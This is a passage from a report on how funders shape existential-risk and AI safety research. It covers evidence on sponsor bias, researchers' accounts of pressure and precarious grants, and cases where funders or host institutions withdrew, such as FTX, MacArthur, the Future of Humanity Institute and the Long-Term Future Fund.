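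If existential-risk researchers behaved the same way, calls for proposals would mostly attract people who already worked on the subject. The large share of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants that went to AI evaluations would then have supported people already working on evaluations more than it drew others to the topic. But NIH scientists have equipment, trained staff and years of expertise tied to one subject, while a junior AI safety researcher may need only a few weeks of reading and a computing budget to change topics.

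She also has more to lose by keeping her current topic. An NIH scientist who ignores a call can enter an open competition with her own idea, whereas Coefficient takes most of its applications through calls. A researcher with no other funder may get no grant if she ignores one. Persuading her to change topics would probably take far less money than Myers estimated for the scientists he studied. An experienced virologist or nuclear strategist, however, might be as hard to persuade as those scientists.

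Steering can also be worth the extra cost. Myers found that the NIH's calls drew more productive scientists, and the value of their better work may have exceeded the added expense. That is somewhat reassuring for funders, but productivity in a funder's chosen subject doesn't show that the funder chose the right one.

### Private money in place of public money

Researchers who lose one source of funding and find another may have to work on different terms. Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, identified 61 narrow US government programmes whose research budgets fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people at 22 universities who had relied on those programmes with about 16,700 who had relied on steadier ones, using records from 2001 to 2017.

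The people affected by a cut lost 14% of their total funding. In fields where private funding existed, their private funding rose by 29%, offsetting part of the loss. They published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing papers were mostly basic research or the kind of work that gets many citations. Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled from about 0.2% a year, but the extra patents tended to be minor. Their chance of starting a high-tech company fell by about 80%, also from about 0.2% a year.

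Babina and colleagues think the best explanation is ownership. A federal grant generally leaves researchers free to publish their results or build a company on them, while contracts with companies give the sponsor broad rights. Of the patents that went to private firms, more than 40% went to a firm that was funding the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. But the researchers they studied also had less money overall, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of a smaller budget from that of a different funder. It also counts companies and non-profits together as private funders, and its publication data cover only biomedicine.

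An earlier version of the study, *The Color of Money*, reported that researchers with more federal funding were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company. The published version does not mention a consistent effect on jobs at established companies, so the earlier claim about where researchers work is a weak basis for conclusions about careers in existential risk.

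Ownership matters much less when the funder is a philanthropist. A donor who wants to reduce existential risk has little use for patents and usually wants people to read the research. The finding is more relevant to academics who take money from an AI company, which may have commercial reasons to own a method or keep a result private.

The finding about timing applies better to existential-risk research. The effects came entirely from researchers who had no recent award when the cut arrived and therefore needed new money soon. A researcher with four years left on her grant can wait for a budget to recover, but people on six-month grants are nearly always close to needing new money. They would also find lost funding harder to replace. The federal programmes that shrank were narrow, and other funders could fill part of the gap. But if Coefficient cut its expected 2026 budget by 40%, the other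 funders on Manifund's list would have to increase their giving by nearly half to replace it.

### Sponsors and favourable results

Medicine also has the best evidence on whether funders get the conclusions they want, because most clinical trial reports name the funder and many trials address similar questions. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials and, like earlier reviewers, found that industry-sponsored research more often favoured the sponsor's product.

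Narrower reviews show that the size of the difference can vary. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares trials funded only by industry with trials that had mixed funding. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* covers 89 economic studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers trials of bacteria and related ingredients added to infant formula.

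| Subject | Favourable, industry funding | Favourable, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited trials | 279 of 303 (92%) | 85 of 106 (80%), mixed funding |
| Statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| Statins for people who already have heart disease | 30 of 30 (100%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Infant formula | 32 of 40 (80%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

The statin studies are the most instructive for existential risk. Studies of patients who already had heart disease mostly reached the same conclusion whoever paid for them, presumably because those patients stand to gain most from the drug. For healthier people, the answer depends more on assumptions about prices, future illness and how long people keep taking their pills. Every industry-sponsored study of this group was favourable, and most of the others were not. An estimate of the probability of extinction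 depends on assumptions at least as heavily, and nobody can check it against an outcome. If researchers do lean towards a funder's view, they can lean a long way without making an identifiable mistake.

The formula trials showed no statistically significant link between funding and conclusions. But the comparison group had only 11 trials, so the review could easily have missed a real difference of the size in the table. Another 16 trials had no clear source of funding, and 10 of those had favourable conclusions.

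A link between sponsor and result doesn't prove that anyone distorted the research. Companies may mainly fund trials of drugs that already look promising, much as a donor may pick researchers who already agree with it. But companies can also test their drug against a weak rival treatment or leave a disappointing result unpublished.

A drug company has a product to sell, whereas a philanthropist makes no money if engineered pandemics turn out to be a serious threat. This should weaken the bias in donor-funded research but doesn't remove it. A foundation's staff may have spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a theory of where the danger lies, and may understandably prefer research that supports it. Existential-risk research also largely lacks a safeguard that medicine has. Reviewers discovered the bias in drug trials by comparing sponsored trials with trials funded by others. When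 most of a field's money comes from one donor, there may be too few studies with other funding to detect a similar bias.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology companies' funding of academics with the well-documented methods of tobacco companies. They argue that both industries have used research money to look socially responsible, influence the questions scientists ask and find sympathetic academics. They want universities to discuss whether to accept such money and on what conditions. Because they argue by analogy and don't compare funded academics with similar academics who took no company money, they cannot show how much the money changed. The analogy is also limited because tobacco companies gained nothing from research that confirmed the harm of smoking, while AI companies have some commercial interest in finding out how their systems fail, since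 customers want reliable products.

Even so, an AI company's motives resemble a drug company's more closely than a philanthropist's do, because evidence that its product is dangerous could reduce its sales or lead to regulation. The medical findings therefore apply more directly to research that AI companies sponsor than to research that Coefficient funds. The OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI, falls in between.

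## What researchers and critics say from experience

Some existential-risk researchers have described how they decided what to publish and how they lived between grants, although reviews of sponsorship like those in medicine may not be possible in their field.

### A critique of the field and the warnings it drew

The most detailed account of pressure over a publication concerns a paper about the field itself. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that what they called the techno-utopian approach dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, whoever has it. By its definitions, they wrote, a billion years of sustainable and equal human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in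 a nuclear war would. They doubted that many people would agree. They wanted the field to separate the study of how extinction might happen from the ethics of what the future should contain, borrow methods from other kinds of risk research, and make its policy recommendations more democratic.

Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In a footnote to their paper, they noted that FHI had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, and that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge centre. They also wrote that the essays of Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, strongly echoed the techno-utopian approach they were criticising.

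When the paper came out, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining one they had written. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the authors had sought out about half of them as likely sceptics. Some reviewers improved the paper by arguing with its content. Others alleged that the authors had bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication. People in the field, often senior scholars, told the authors privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The authors said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Other people thanked them in private, and some who agreed with the arguments asked not to be named.

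Cremer and Kemp saw or heard all of this themselves. They also inferred that the people who opposed publication did so largely because they were afraid of offending funders. They could judge this better than an outsider, since some of those people had talked to them about funding. But a reviewer who thinks a paper is bad may also bring up funding because it is a more tactful objection. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the concerns about losing funding were justified, and her account does not mention any grant that a funder refused or withdrew.

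The account is therefore decent evidence that some senior people expected funders to punish criticism and warned others about it. Such warnings can change what people write even if the funder would not have punished them. A junior researcher who hears one from her mentor cannot easily test it, and the mentor may never have tested it either.

A few critics keeping their funding would not settle whether criticising a funder puts grants at risk. If each of five critics had a 2% risk of losing their next grant as a result, all five would keep their funding about 90% of the time. If the risk were 20%, all five would still keep it about 33% of the time. With twenty critics, those figures would be 67% and 1%, so twenty critics all keeping their funding would be much stronger evidence that the risk is low. But few researchers would criticise a funder if they believed the risk was 20%. Grantees also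 lose funding for other reasons, so someone would have to compare the critics with similar researchers who had kept quiet.

Published accounts are also a poor guide to how common the fear is. The most frightened people say nothing, which makes the fear look rarer than it is. But people who had a bad experience publishing a critique have more reason to write about it than people whose critiques caused no trouble. One participant in the debate over the paper stayed anonymous, saying that open disagreement would probably destroy any chance of a job or grant from effective-altruist organisations. Nobody can check that person's circumstances, but requiring names would have excluded them.

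A survey could do better if it reached rejected applicants and people who had left, as well as current grantees. Respondents would also need to trust that funders couldn't identify them, which is hard to guarantee in a small field where a job title and a research topic may be enough to identify someone. MATS's extension survey found plenty of worry about funding, but people who worry about their next grant don't necessarily censor themselves.

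### How others answered

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry the authors had been through this. He offered to fund or otherwise help people who wanted to write in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. His offer counts against the simplest version of the fear, that nobody with influence over money would support dissent. But he made it in public, after the paper had come out, and it did not commit any foundation. A programme officer reading a renewal application in private has much less reason to be generous to a critic.

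Other people said that colleagues had objected to the paper because it was weak. One critic thought it tried to cover too much and asserted points that it should have argued for. The critic's main example was differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had said it was unclear why this would be more feasible than banning the dangerous technologies. The critic wondered how they could have consulted more than 20 reviewers without discussing the case for it. In the critic's view, a funder may reasonably stop paying someone who keeps making bad arguments, but the critic later added that this paper was well within acceptable limits and that Cremer and Kemp should not lose funding over it.

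The authors replied that they had meant to list open questions and that answering every objection would have made the paper far longer. They also complained of a double standard, saying that the field had adopted differential technological development with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it, while reviewers demanded an unusually high standard of proof from its critics.

Both sides could be right, since a paper can be too broad and still get harsher treatment because of the people it criticises. A funder who disagrees with a critique will also find it hard to tell how much of his low opinion of it comes from the disagreement. One participant pointed out that having more funders would help, as long as they did not defer to one another, because repeated refusals would then be better evidence that the work was weak.

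Another reply was that funders may support work that shares their aims. Others in the debate distinguished between a funder's subject and its conclusions. An animal-rights foundation could require applicants to care about animal suffering and still fund someone who finds that its favourite campaign doesn't work. This distinction is useful, but it only partly protects Cremer and Kemp, because they questioned what should count as an existential catastrophe, which comes close to questioning the donor's aim. A foundation that wants to protect humanity's long-term potential could turn down their next proposal on principle, without wishing to punish them.

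Some participants also thought funders should refuse to fund work that would spread dangerous information, such as ways to make a biological weapon. Nobody claimed that the paper contained such information. But the exception matters in biosecurity, where a funder may have a good reason to discourage publication but be unable to explain it fully in public.

The paper stayed in circulation. In May 2023, about a year and a half after it appeared, the authors' two institutions held a joint workshop on pluralism in existential-risk studies. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) presented the same argument as a chapter in a book from an academic publisher, including the criticism of techno-utopian ideas and the footnoted concern about rich donors. Their critique therefore became part of the field's published literature, although this is little evidence of whether making it harmed them personally.

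### A proposal to spread the power to fund

The workshop led to Futerman and colleagues' *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023). Its 18 signatories included Anders Sandberg of FHI and SJ Beard of the Cambridge centre. Although the signatories disagreed about methods, evidence, ethics and even the definition of existential risk, they agreed that the power to support different approaches should be spread through the community "rather than allocated by a few actors and funders".

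They mainly argue that the evidence about existential risks is too sparse to justify relying on one approach. If several sets of assumptions are about equally reasonable, a field that funds research based on only one may miss a danger another would have found. They also argue that disagreement can produce ideas nobody would have reached alone, and that a broader community could build wider political coalitions. They think no single donor can represent all the values at stake, since people are uncertain about ethics too.

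The statement acknowledges that the most influential people would have to give up some power, that there would be more conflict, and that the field would take longer to agree on priorities. That delay could be a serious problem if a particular risk is urgent. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years may reasonably prefer a field that can agree quickly, even if it is more likely to agree on the wrong thing.

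The statement does not explain who would hold the money or how the community would decide. Even the S-process leaves the donor in charge of the evaluators. To spread the power, donors would have to give up the choice of grants, perhaps to elected evaluators or a lottery. The signatories could not make donors do this. A donor who believes one approach is much better than the others would also have to accept some of the money going to work she considers nearly useless.

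Some readers criticised the statement as vague. One wanted lists of the approaches that did and did not deserve more attention. Another suspected that "diversity" here meant left-wing environmentalism, since nobody seemed to be asking for more supporters of Donald Trump. A commenter who seemed to know the Cambridge centre well said that some unorthodox groups promote themselves far more actively than others, so if the field opens up, people in it may hear mostly from those groups. Futerman agreed and gave this problem as one reason to distribute funding power.

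The statement is also relevant to the fear that Cremer and Kemp described. Eighteen people, including one from an institute that depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, publicly signed a complaint about the power of funders. But they named no funder, didn't call anyone's research mistaken, and were safer because they signed as a group. Researchers may feel free to make a general complaint and still avoid criticising a particular donor's grants.

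### Complaints about which subjects the money favours

In 2019, the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Open Philanthropy was giving large grants to a few groups, that researchers were turning towards the risks it had chosen, and that it was not accountable to the public. Cremer and Kemp counted $99 million in Open Philanthropy grants for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021, a large sum for a small field.

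One counter-argument is that this was new money. Governments and public health agencies already paid for work on ordinary outbreaks, so a donor interested in pandemics that might end civilisation could fill a gap without taking anything from other work. But the field has a limited number of experienced people. If a leading group moves to extreme pandemics, it has less time for smaller, more likely ones, even if nobody's budget has shrunk. Myers's research on NIH scientists suggests that it takes a lot of money to get established scientists to change subjects, so the grants may have had more effect on which subjects newcomers chose.

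Giving large grants to a few groups can also be sensible when few groups can do the work, and it gives each one more security than a series of small awards would. The complaint about accountability is harder to answer. Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, so outsiders can see where the money went, but outsiders could not vote its staff out or appeal a refusal. A public agency has formal review procedures and a legislature that can question it, but it may neglect a risk for decades because no voters ask about it.

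COVID-19, which began to spread within a year of Lentzos's article, does not settle the dispute. It showed that pandemics deserved more money than they had been getting. But it came nowhere near causing extinction, so it supports those who want to focus on likelier outbreaks as much as it supports Open Philanthropy.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who signed the pluralism statement, argues more broadly in *Epistemics* that effective altruists use money to influence what researchers study and discuss. His examples include research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium, and $1.5 million for short arguments about the risks of AI. One distortion he identifies is that money makes ideas seem more authoritative than they are. This could happen even if every paper were sincere, because a reader who sees an Oxford institute and a large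 literature may not realise that one group of donors paid for both.

Thorstad presents these points as sketches, not as a full defence of his claims. Examples of generous spending don't show how much the money changed anyone's opinion. Someone can also win a prize for arguing that the donor is wrong. A prize's effect depends on the question and on the judges, whom entrants will try to persuade.

### Outside observers of AI safety

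In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) also studied prize competitions, along with forecasting, research papers, and online community-building through forums and career advice, as four places where people in AI safety develop and spread their ideas. They asked how the community sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational habits. An "epistemic culture" is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge.

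They conclude that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge support each other. They open with an invented computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the recommended books and forums, and chooses a career in AI safety. Later she realises that the community that shaped her decisions is also influencing companies and governments. On this account, a donor who pays for student groups, career advice and prizes can influence the field's conclusions years before anyone applies for a research grant.

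*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this work, which it calls an ethnography. The paper highlights the community's reliance on trust and reputation and the danger that everyone will come to think alike. It proposes a code under which researchers would document their work, share it publicly and let others verify it. Outsiders could then challenge funded results more easily, but the code wouldn't show them which questions had gone unfunded.

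Ahmed and her co-authors describe a culture, but a description alone cannot show how much of that culture depends on money. People who worry about the same danger would probably find one another and share jargon even without donors. Many academic disciplines also recruit students through inspiring books and teach them what counts as good evidence. Comparing the field with another young field that had less money, or more varied donors, would help separate the effects of funding from those of a shared interest.

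Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed and three other critics in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed said she began her study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors used his grants to pay for time off from teaching to do research. According to Ahmed, they saw the money as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

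Her story can support two different conclusions. One is that the professors may have lent their reputations to a project they did not understand. The other is that the donor would mainly have influenced which research people had time to do. A professor who takes a semester off teaching and never learns what her donor believes can hardly be adjusting her conclusions to please him, and she has less reason to try because she has a permanent job to return to.

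Ahmed also said the community lacked a culture of disclosure. She and her colleagues had seen people on forums suggest not mentioning a project's links to effective altruism. If this is common, readers can't take a donor's views into account, because they don't know who the donor is. Declaring funding is an easy remedy that medical journals have long used, but it doesn't make researchers less dependent on the money.

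Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, said that papers about power in AI had been hard to get published. Earlier reviewers had found some of them too negative or too general. This resembles what happened to Cremer and Kemp, and the same doubt applies, because people whose papers were rejected are not neutral judges of the reviews. The interview also included nobody speaking for the community being criticised.

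*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the journalism outlet Transformer, takes a more mixed view. By building their own intellectual system outside universities, AI safety researchers escaped some of academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths. People who work alone on grants tend to feel both effects strongly.

### Working alone on a grant

Some independent researchers love the work. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months spent trying out different parts of AI alignment, with a week or two on each problem, and calls the experience fantastic. The main attraction was the freedom to work each day on whatever seemed most interesting. Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* warns that independent researchers have to find their own agenda, but says the right sort of person will see this as a very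 big advantage.

These accounts are good evidence that a grant can give someone more daily freedom than most jobs do. But two months is too short to include a renewal, and Wentworth, one of the few individuals with a large Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendation in 2025, is unusually successful. A reader of his guide warned that some people long for the lifestyle but lack the savings to survive if it goes wrong.

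The same freedom can leave beginners without help. *My first year in AI alignment* says that many people who try independent research find too little structure or information. *Some advice on independent research* says that people who can already do good research alone tend to get job offers, while those who can't yet need the mentors that a doctorate or a company would provide. Independent research may therefore suit relatively few people, even though those who fail to get a job are the most likely to try it.

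*Independent research* quotes a report for the Long-Term Future Fund in which Daniel Eth wrote that the biggest danger for long-term independent researchers is drifting away from a field's real concerns. He also mentioned the lack of feedback on both projects and research skills. But a funder and a researcher might disagree about whether the work has drifted or is original, and a researcher who works alone has no colleagues to vouch for her.

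The fullest account of failure is *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), by a software developer in southern Japan who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. The researcher Paul Christiano paid for nine months of his work. The developer settled on $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance, taxes and savings for periods without a grant. He then applied to two funds. Both rejected him, and he knew of no other promising source of funding.

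He explains how his difficulties reinforced one another. Winning a grant required results and good relationships with people the funders trusted. Getting results required time to study, and building relationships required travel, because he lived far from the main research centres and didn't want to move his family. He needed money for both. AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find funding to support himself while it ran.

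He insisted people had treated him well, and he blamed himself more than the funders. He had only a bachelor's degree, and he thought his biggest mistake had been trying to produce results and get hired before he had learned enough machine learning. A single job application could take him a week. He wished he had found a patient mentor in 2016 to tell him to study for a year or two first.

The funders may well have been right to refuse him, given what they knew. But the account shows how short-term funding can produce the weak record that later justifies a refusal. Someone with nine months of funding has to show results almost at once, and a year spent on mathematics would look unproductive.

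It's unclear how typical he was. In a reply, Linda Linsefors said that many aspiring AI safety researchers were struggling, and she guessed that most people in his position would quit within a few years without better support, though she had only just begun interviewing them. Conditions have also changed since 2020. Someone like him could now apply for a BlueDot Career Transition Grant, and there are many more fellowships, although most of them would still require him to leave home for several months.

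These accounts all come from AI alignment, where a person can do some research with a laptop. Biologists who need a laboratory could hardly work this way, and a nuclear policy researcher may need an institution's name to get a meeting with officials.

Another reader of the developer's account described doing research without a funder. This person had given up on alignment in the mid-2000s, become a software engineer, and returned to the subject in 2017 as an unpaid hobby. The engineer's salary paid the bills, so no grantmaker could end the research, but it had to be done in spare time.

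## What happened when a funder or host institution withdrew

Few researchers have a software engineer's salary to live on if their funding stops. Since 2020, people in these fields have lost support because a donor committed fraud, two foundations changed strategy, a university decided to close an institute, and fund managers wanted to do other work.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund opened to the public in late February 2022 with money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. By June, FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about a quarter as much in nine years. The Future Fund had put about $30 million into biological risks and recovery from catastrophe, as much as Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in all of 2024.

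Most of the money went to organisations, but 119 grants were for less than $50,000, totalling about $2 million, or roughly $17,000 each. More than 20 went to university students for summer study and research. The fund also made over 30 career grants, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. One went to a law graduate whose paper on biological weapons had impressed a regrantor. The fund approved his grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm's job offer. It cited this as an example of the value of speed, but he had given up the job for money from a donor that collapsed before the end of the year.

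The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Four days later, another Fortune report (2022) still described the status of all the grants as unclear. Grantees had received no notice, and the staff who had approved their grants had left.

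Grantees who had already received their money faced a different problem, which was that they might have to return it. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate, which holds its remaining assets, reclaim some payments the company made before it failed and share the money among creditors. FTX had made over 1,200 charitable donations. A court-appointed examiner, quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*, found that the estate's lawyers had pursued the largest donations first. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. They had decided that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth, but many people with grants of less than $50,000 had received demand letters anyway.

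According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the deadline for new court claims against grantees passed in November 2024, except for grantees who had signed an agreement to extend it. Until then, someone who had spent a $30,000 grant on rent and food might still have had to repay it.

Organisations fared differently, partly because some had already spent the money. BERI, a charity that supports university researchers on existential risk, returned all its FTX funds. Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, paid FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. In a statement posted in the discussion of *Habryka's quick takes*, it said that none of its projects would have to contribute any more.

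Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had already spent almost all of its roughly $4 million. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that he had offered FTX's bankruptcy estate about $700,000, a large part of what Lightcone had left, and that the estate refused without a counter-offer. *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (PacerMonitor, 2024) shows that the estate sued Lightcone and its parent charity in May 2024. The estate claimed about $5 million, including a $1 million deposit that Habryka says Lightcone never owned. Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until around the third quarter. Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined.

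Some people who replied to Habryka were less sympathetic. One asked why Lightcone hadn't given the money back when Effective Ventures had. Another pointed out that a charity had at least got some work done with its donation, while FTX's victims had got nothing from it.

In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees in AI safety, biosecurity and community-building, including people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for creditors. It warned that funding was not guaranteed and that staff would apply their usual standard. Stern, writing for the foundation, offered to forward applications to other large donors. Open Philanthropy eventually recorded $753,162 in career support for individuals, and lists its grants to affected organisations separately. It is hard to tell how much of the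 loss this covered without a total for the Future Fund's unpaid grants to individuals.

Open Philanthropy also had less to give at the time. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it paused longtermist funding that November because of FTX's collapse and a fall in the share price of Meta, the source of much of Moskovitz's wealth. It later resumed funding with a higher bar for grants. The field's two largest donors were both exposed to the same bad year for technology and cryptocurrency, although they had looked independent of each other.

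### The MacArthur Foundation and nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s, both at arms-control groups and at university centres that train specialists. By common estimates, it supplied between a third and a half of the field's philanthropic funding, which totalled only a few tens of millions of dollars a year. From 2015 it concentrated on reducing the world's stocks of the materials needed for nuclear bombs. An outside evaluation found little prospect of reaching that goal, and in 2021 the foundation announced it would leave the field.

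The foundation made a last set of grants that ran until about 2023, so the director of a research centre had roughly two years to look for other donors or let contracts run out. This notice was of limited help because all the foundation's grantees were looking for new donors at the same time. If a donor with 40% of a field's money leaves and the others give no more than before, the field has to shrink by 40% however well each organisation plans.

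Younger researchers probably lost the most. Tham and colleagues found that when NIH grants arrived late, doctoral students and postdocs left but faculty did not. Nuclear research centres similarly have a few established researchers and a succession of fellows on short contracts. Nobody appears to have tracked nuclear fellows before and after MacArthur's exit, so the size of the effect is unknown.

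Longview Philanthropy became a new source of money, but it too had relied on the Future Fund, which gave it $15 million in 2022 for grants on nuclear weapons policy and other subjects. Nuclear researchers who had lost MacArthur funding and hoped for some of this money saw a second donor fail within about two years. Fortune noted that Longview's website listed the Future Fund's chief executive as an adviser. Longview still runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy.

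### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute still had willing donors when it closed. But its researchers were Oxford employees, so it couldn't hire anyone, extend a contract or accept a grant without the university's agreement.

By the institute's account, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

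A freeze on hiring and contract extensions can empty an institute of this kind without any dismissals. Suppose everyone has a three-year contract and a third of the contracts end each year. The institute would lose a third of its original staff each year and have nobody left after three. The real decline took longer, so some people must have had extensions or later end dates. Staff had years of warning but could not use the time to raise money, as a threatened non-profit normally would.

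The university gave a much shorter account, saying that it had decided to close the institute after one of its regular reviews of how best to organise its research. It acknowledged the institute's contribution to the field and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. It did not publicly explain the freeze. A philosophy faculty could reasonably object to being responsible for a growing staff, many of them not philosophers, whose pay depended on donations. Sandberg thought the institute had put too little effort into its relations with the faculty.

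The AI governance team survived as a group because it had left for a non-profit in 2021. Bostrom left Oxford and set up his own organisation. Other former staff went to AI companies and research groups, some at Oxford. Donors could support these people individually, but they couldn't restore the shared office or the use of the university's name.

### Good Ventures' change of plan

Good Ventures was still increasing its total giving when it withdrew from several areas in 2024. It said these areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. People working in those areas could lose a far larger share of their funding. For example, a donor that gives $500 million a year can remove a small field's entire $5 million budget by moving 1% of its giving elsewhere.

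The announcement did not list the areas, so donors who wanted to help fill the gap first had to find out which ones they were. Open Philanthropy mentioned one that its staff had hoped to explore, research on whether AI systems could have moral status, often called "digital minds". In the public discussion that followed, others added the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Good Ventures had told affected grantees before the announcement and apologised to them, adding that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

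Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. Habryka, whose organisation was among those affected, suspected this was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz and Tuna did not believe in the work. Moskovitz replied that he generally thought the areas valuable, but that each one used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He had tried to make finer distinctions, but found that his first impressions of a grant did not reliably predict how he would feel about the results.

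One participant suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent organisation and let it choose the grants. This would have protected small areas if Good Ventures later changed its mind. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible for every grant. This had happened in San Francisco, when a group he had funded for other work went on to support a controversial district attorney.

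Participants also discussed why the field had so few other donors. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had discouraged his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which he had hoped would attract more donors. Another participant thought it natural for Tallinn, who was already funding both, to continue. Moskovitz regretted the lost time. He said FTX's arrival had made it feel as though more donors were on the way, and that this no longer felt true once FTX was gone.

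Another participant pointed out that non-profits in the field often receive just enough to pay for a project. A growing business might spend 20% to 60% of its budget on finding customers, while a charity given $200,000 for a $200,000 project has nothing left for finding donors. Funders who want grantees to depend on them less may therefore have to pay for fundraising as well as research.

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider some other excluded areas case by case, including broad studies of humanity's future. This would have come too late for a researcher whose one-year grant ended soon after the withdrawal. There were a few other donors. Manifund mentions a private fund for digital minds at Longview and Macroscopic's interest in the welfare of AI systems.

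### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 because the people running it wanted to do other things. By then few researchers depended on it for their income, since it had made only 20 grants the year before. Its closure mattered more to future applicants, who lost a well-known place to ask for a small grant at any time without an introduction.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for stepping back. When it started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but several larger programmes now did. The fund relied on part-time managers who spent most of their time on research or on running organisations, because he thought this work gave them better judgement, but processing many small applications needed full-time staff. The managers also thought they could do more good elsewhere, and one of them, Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

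Parikh's other reason was legal. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was responsible for its grants. A charity must be able to show that money it gives to a person or company serves a charitable purpose, and US law limits its lobbying. The grants Parikh was most excited about often went to individuals, to companies, or to work close to policy and advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the centre to legal and reputational risks. He noticed that he had begun to consider only grants the centre could easily handle. He thought the centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

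This kind of limit is hard to see from outside. An applicant with an unusual project may think the managers disliked her idea when the obstacle was the paperwork, and a list of grants would not show which was the reason.

The managers could have handed the fund to a new team, but they thought its record reflected their judgement and that donors had given on that basis. They decided to spend most of the remaining $2.8 million or so through Lightcone Commons and use the rest to help start the Transformative AI Fund. Where they had permission to share pending applications, they moved almost all of them to Lightcone Commons.

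Those applicants then had to wait, because Lightcone Commons closed its first round on 23 August and expected to have recommendations around 23 October. By 1 November, according to Manifund, it had not published any results, although it seemed to have told some applicants theirs, and one had announced a $275,000 grant. Lightcone Commons hopes to move to monthly rounds, which would make the wait much shorter.

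EA Funds runs the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and was hiring a second grantmaker when it launched. The fund takes applications from individuals at any time and plans to publish quarterly reports. EA Funds recognises that slow decisions can push applicants into a doctorate or a safer job, but it warned that its replies would be slow at first. The fund will support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons only where that work overlaps with AI, because it sees fewer opportunities in those fields and has little expertise in them. Individuals in those fields therefore lost a possible funder, while individuals in AI safety largely regained one.

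Some of the same people will judge applications to the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin heads the fund, Parikh advises it, and both are evaluators for Lightcone Commons, along with Habryka. But Lightcone Commons has a dozen other evaluators and uses a version of the S-process, so an applicant whom Parikh and Lundin both turned down could still succeed there.

### Which protections would have helped

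A researcher worried about losing support might look for a second donor, build up savings or avoid depending on a host. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each step would have helped.

| Withdrawal | Second donor | Savings | No host institution |
|---|---|---|---|
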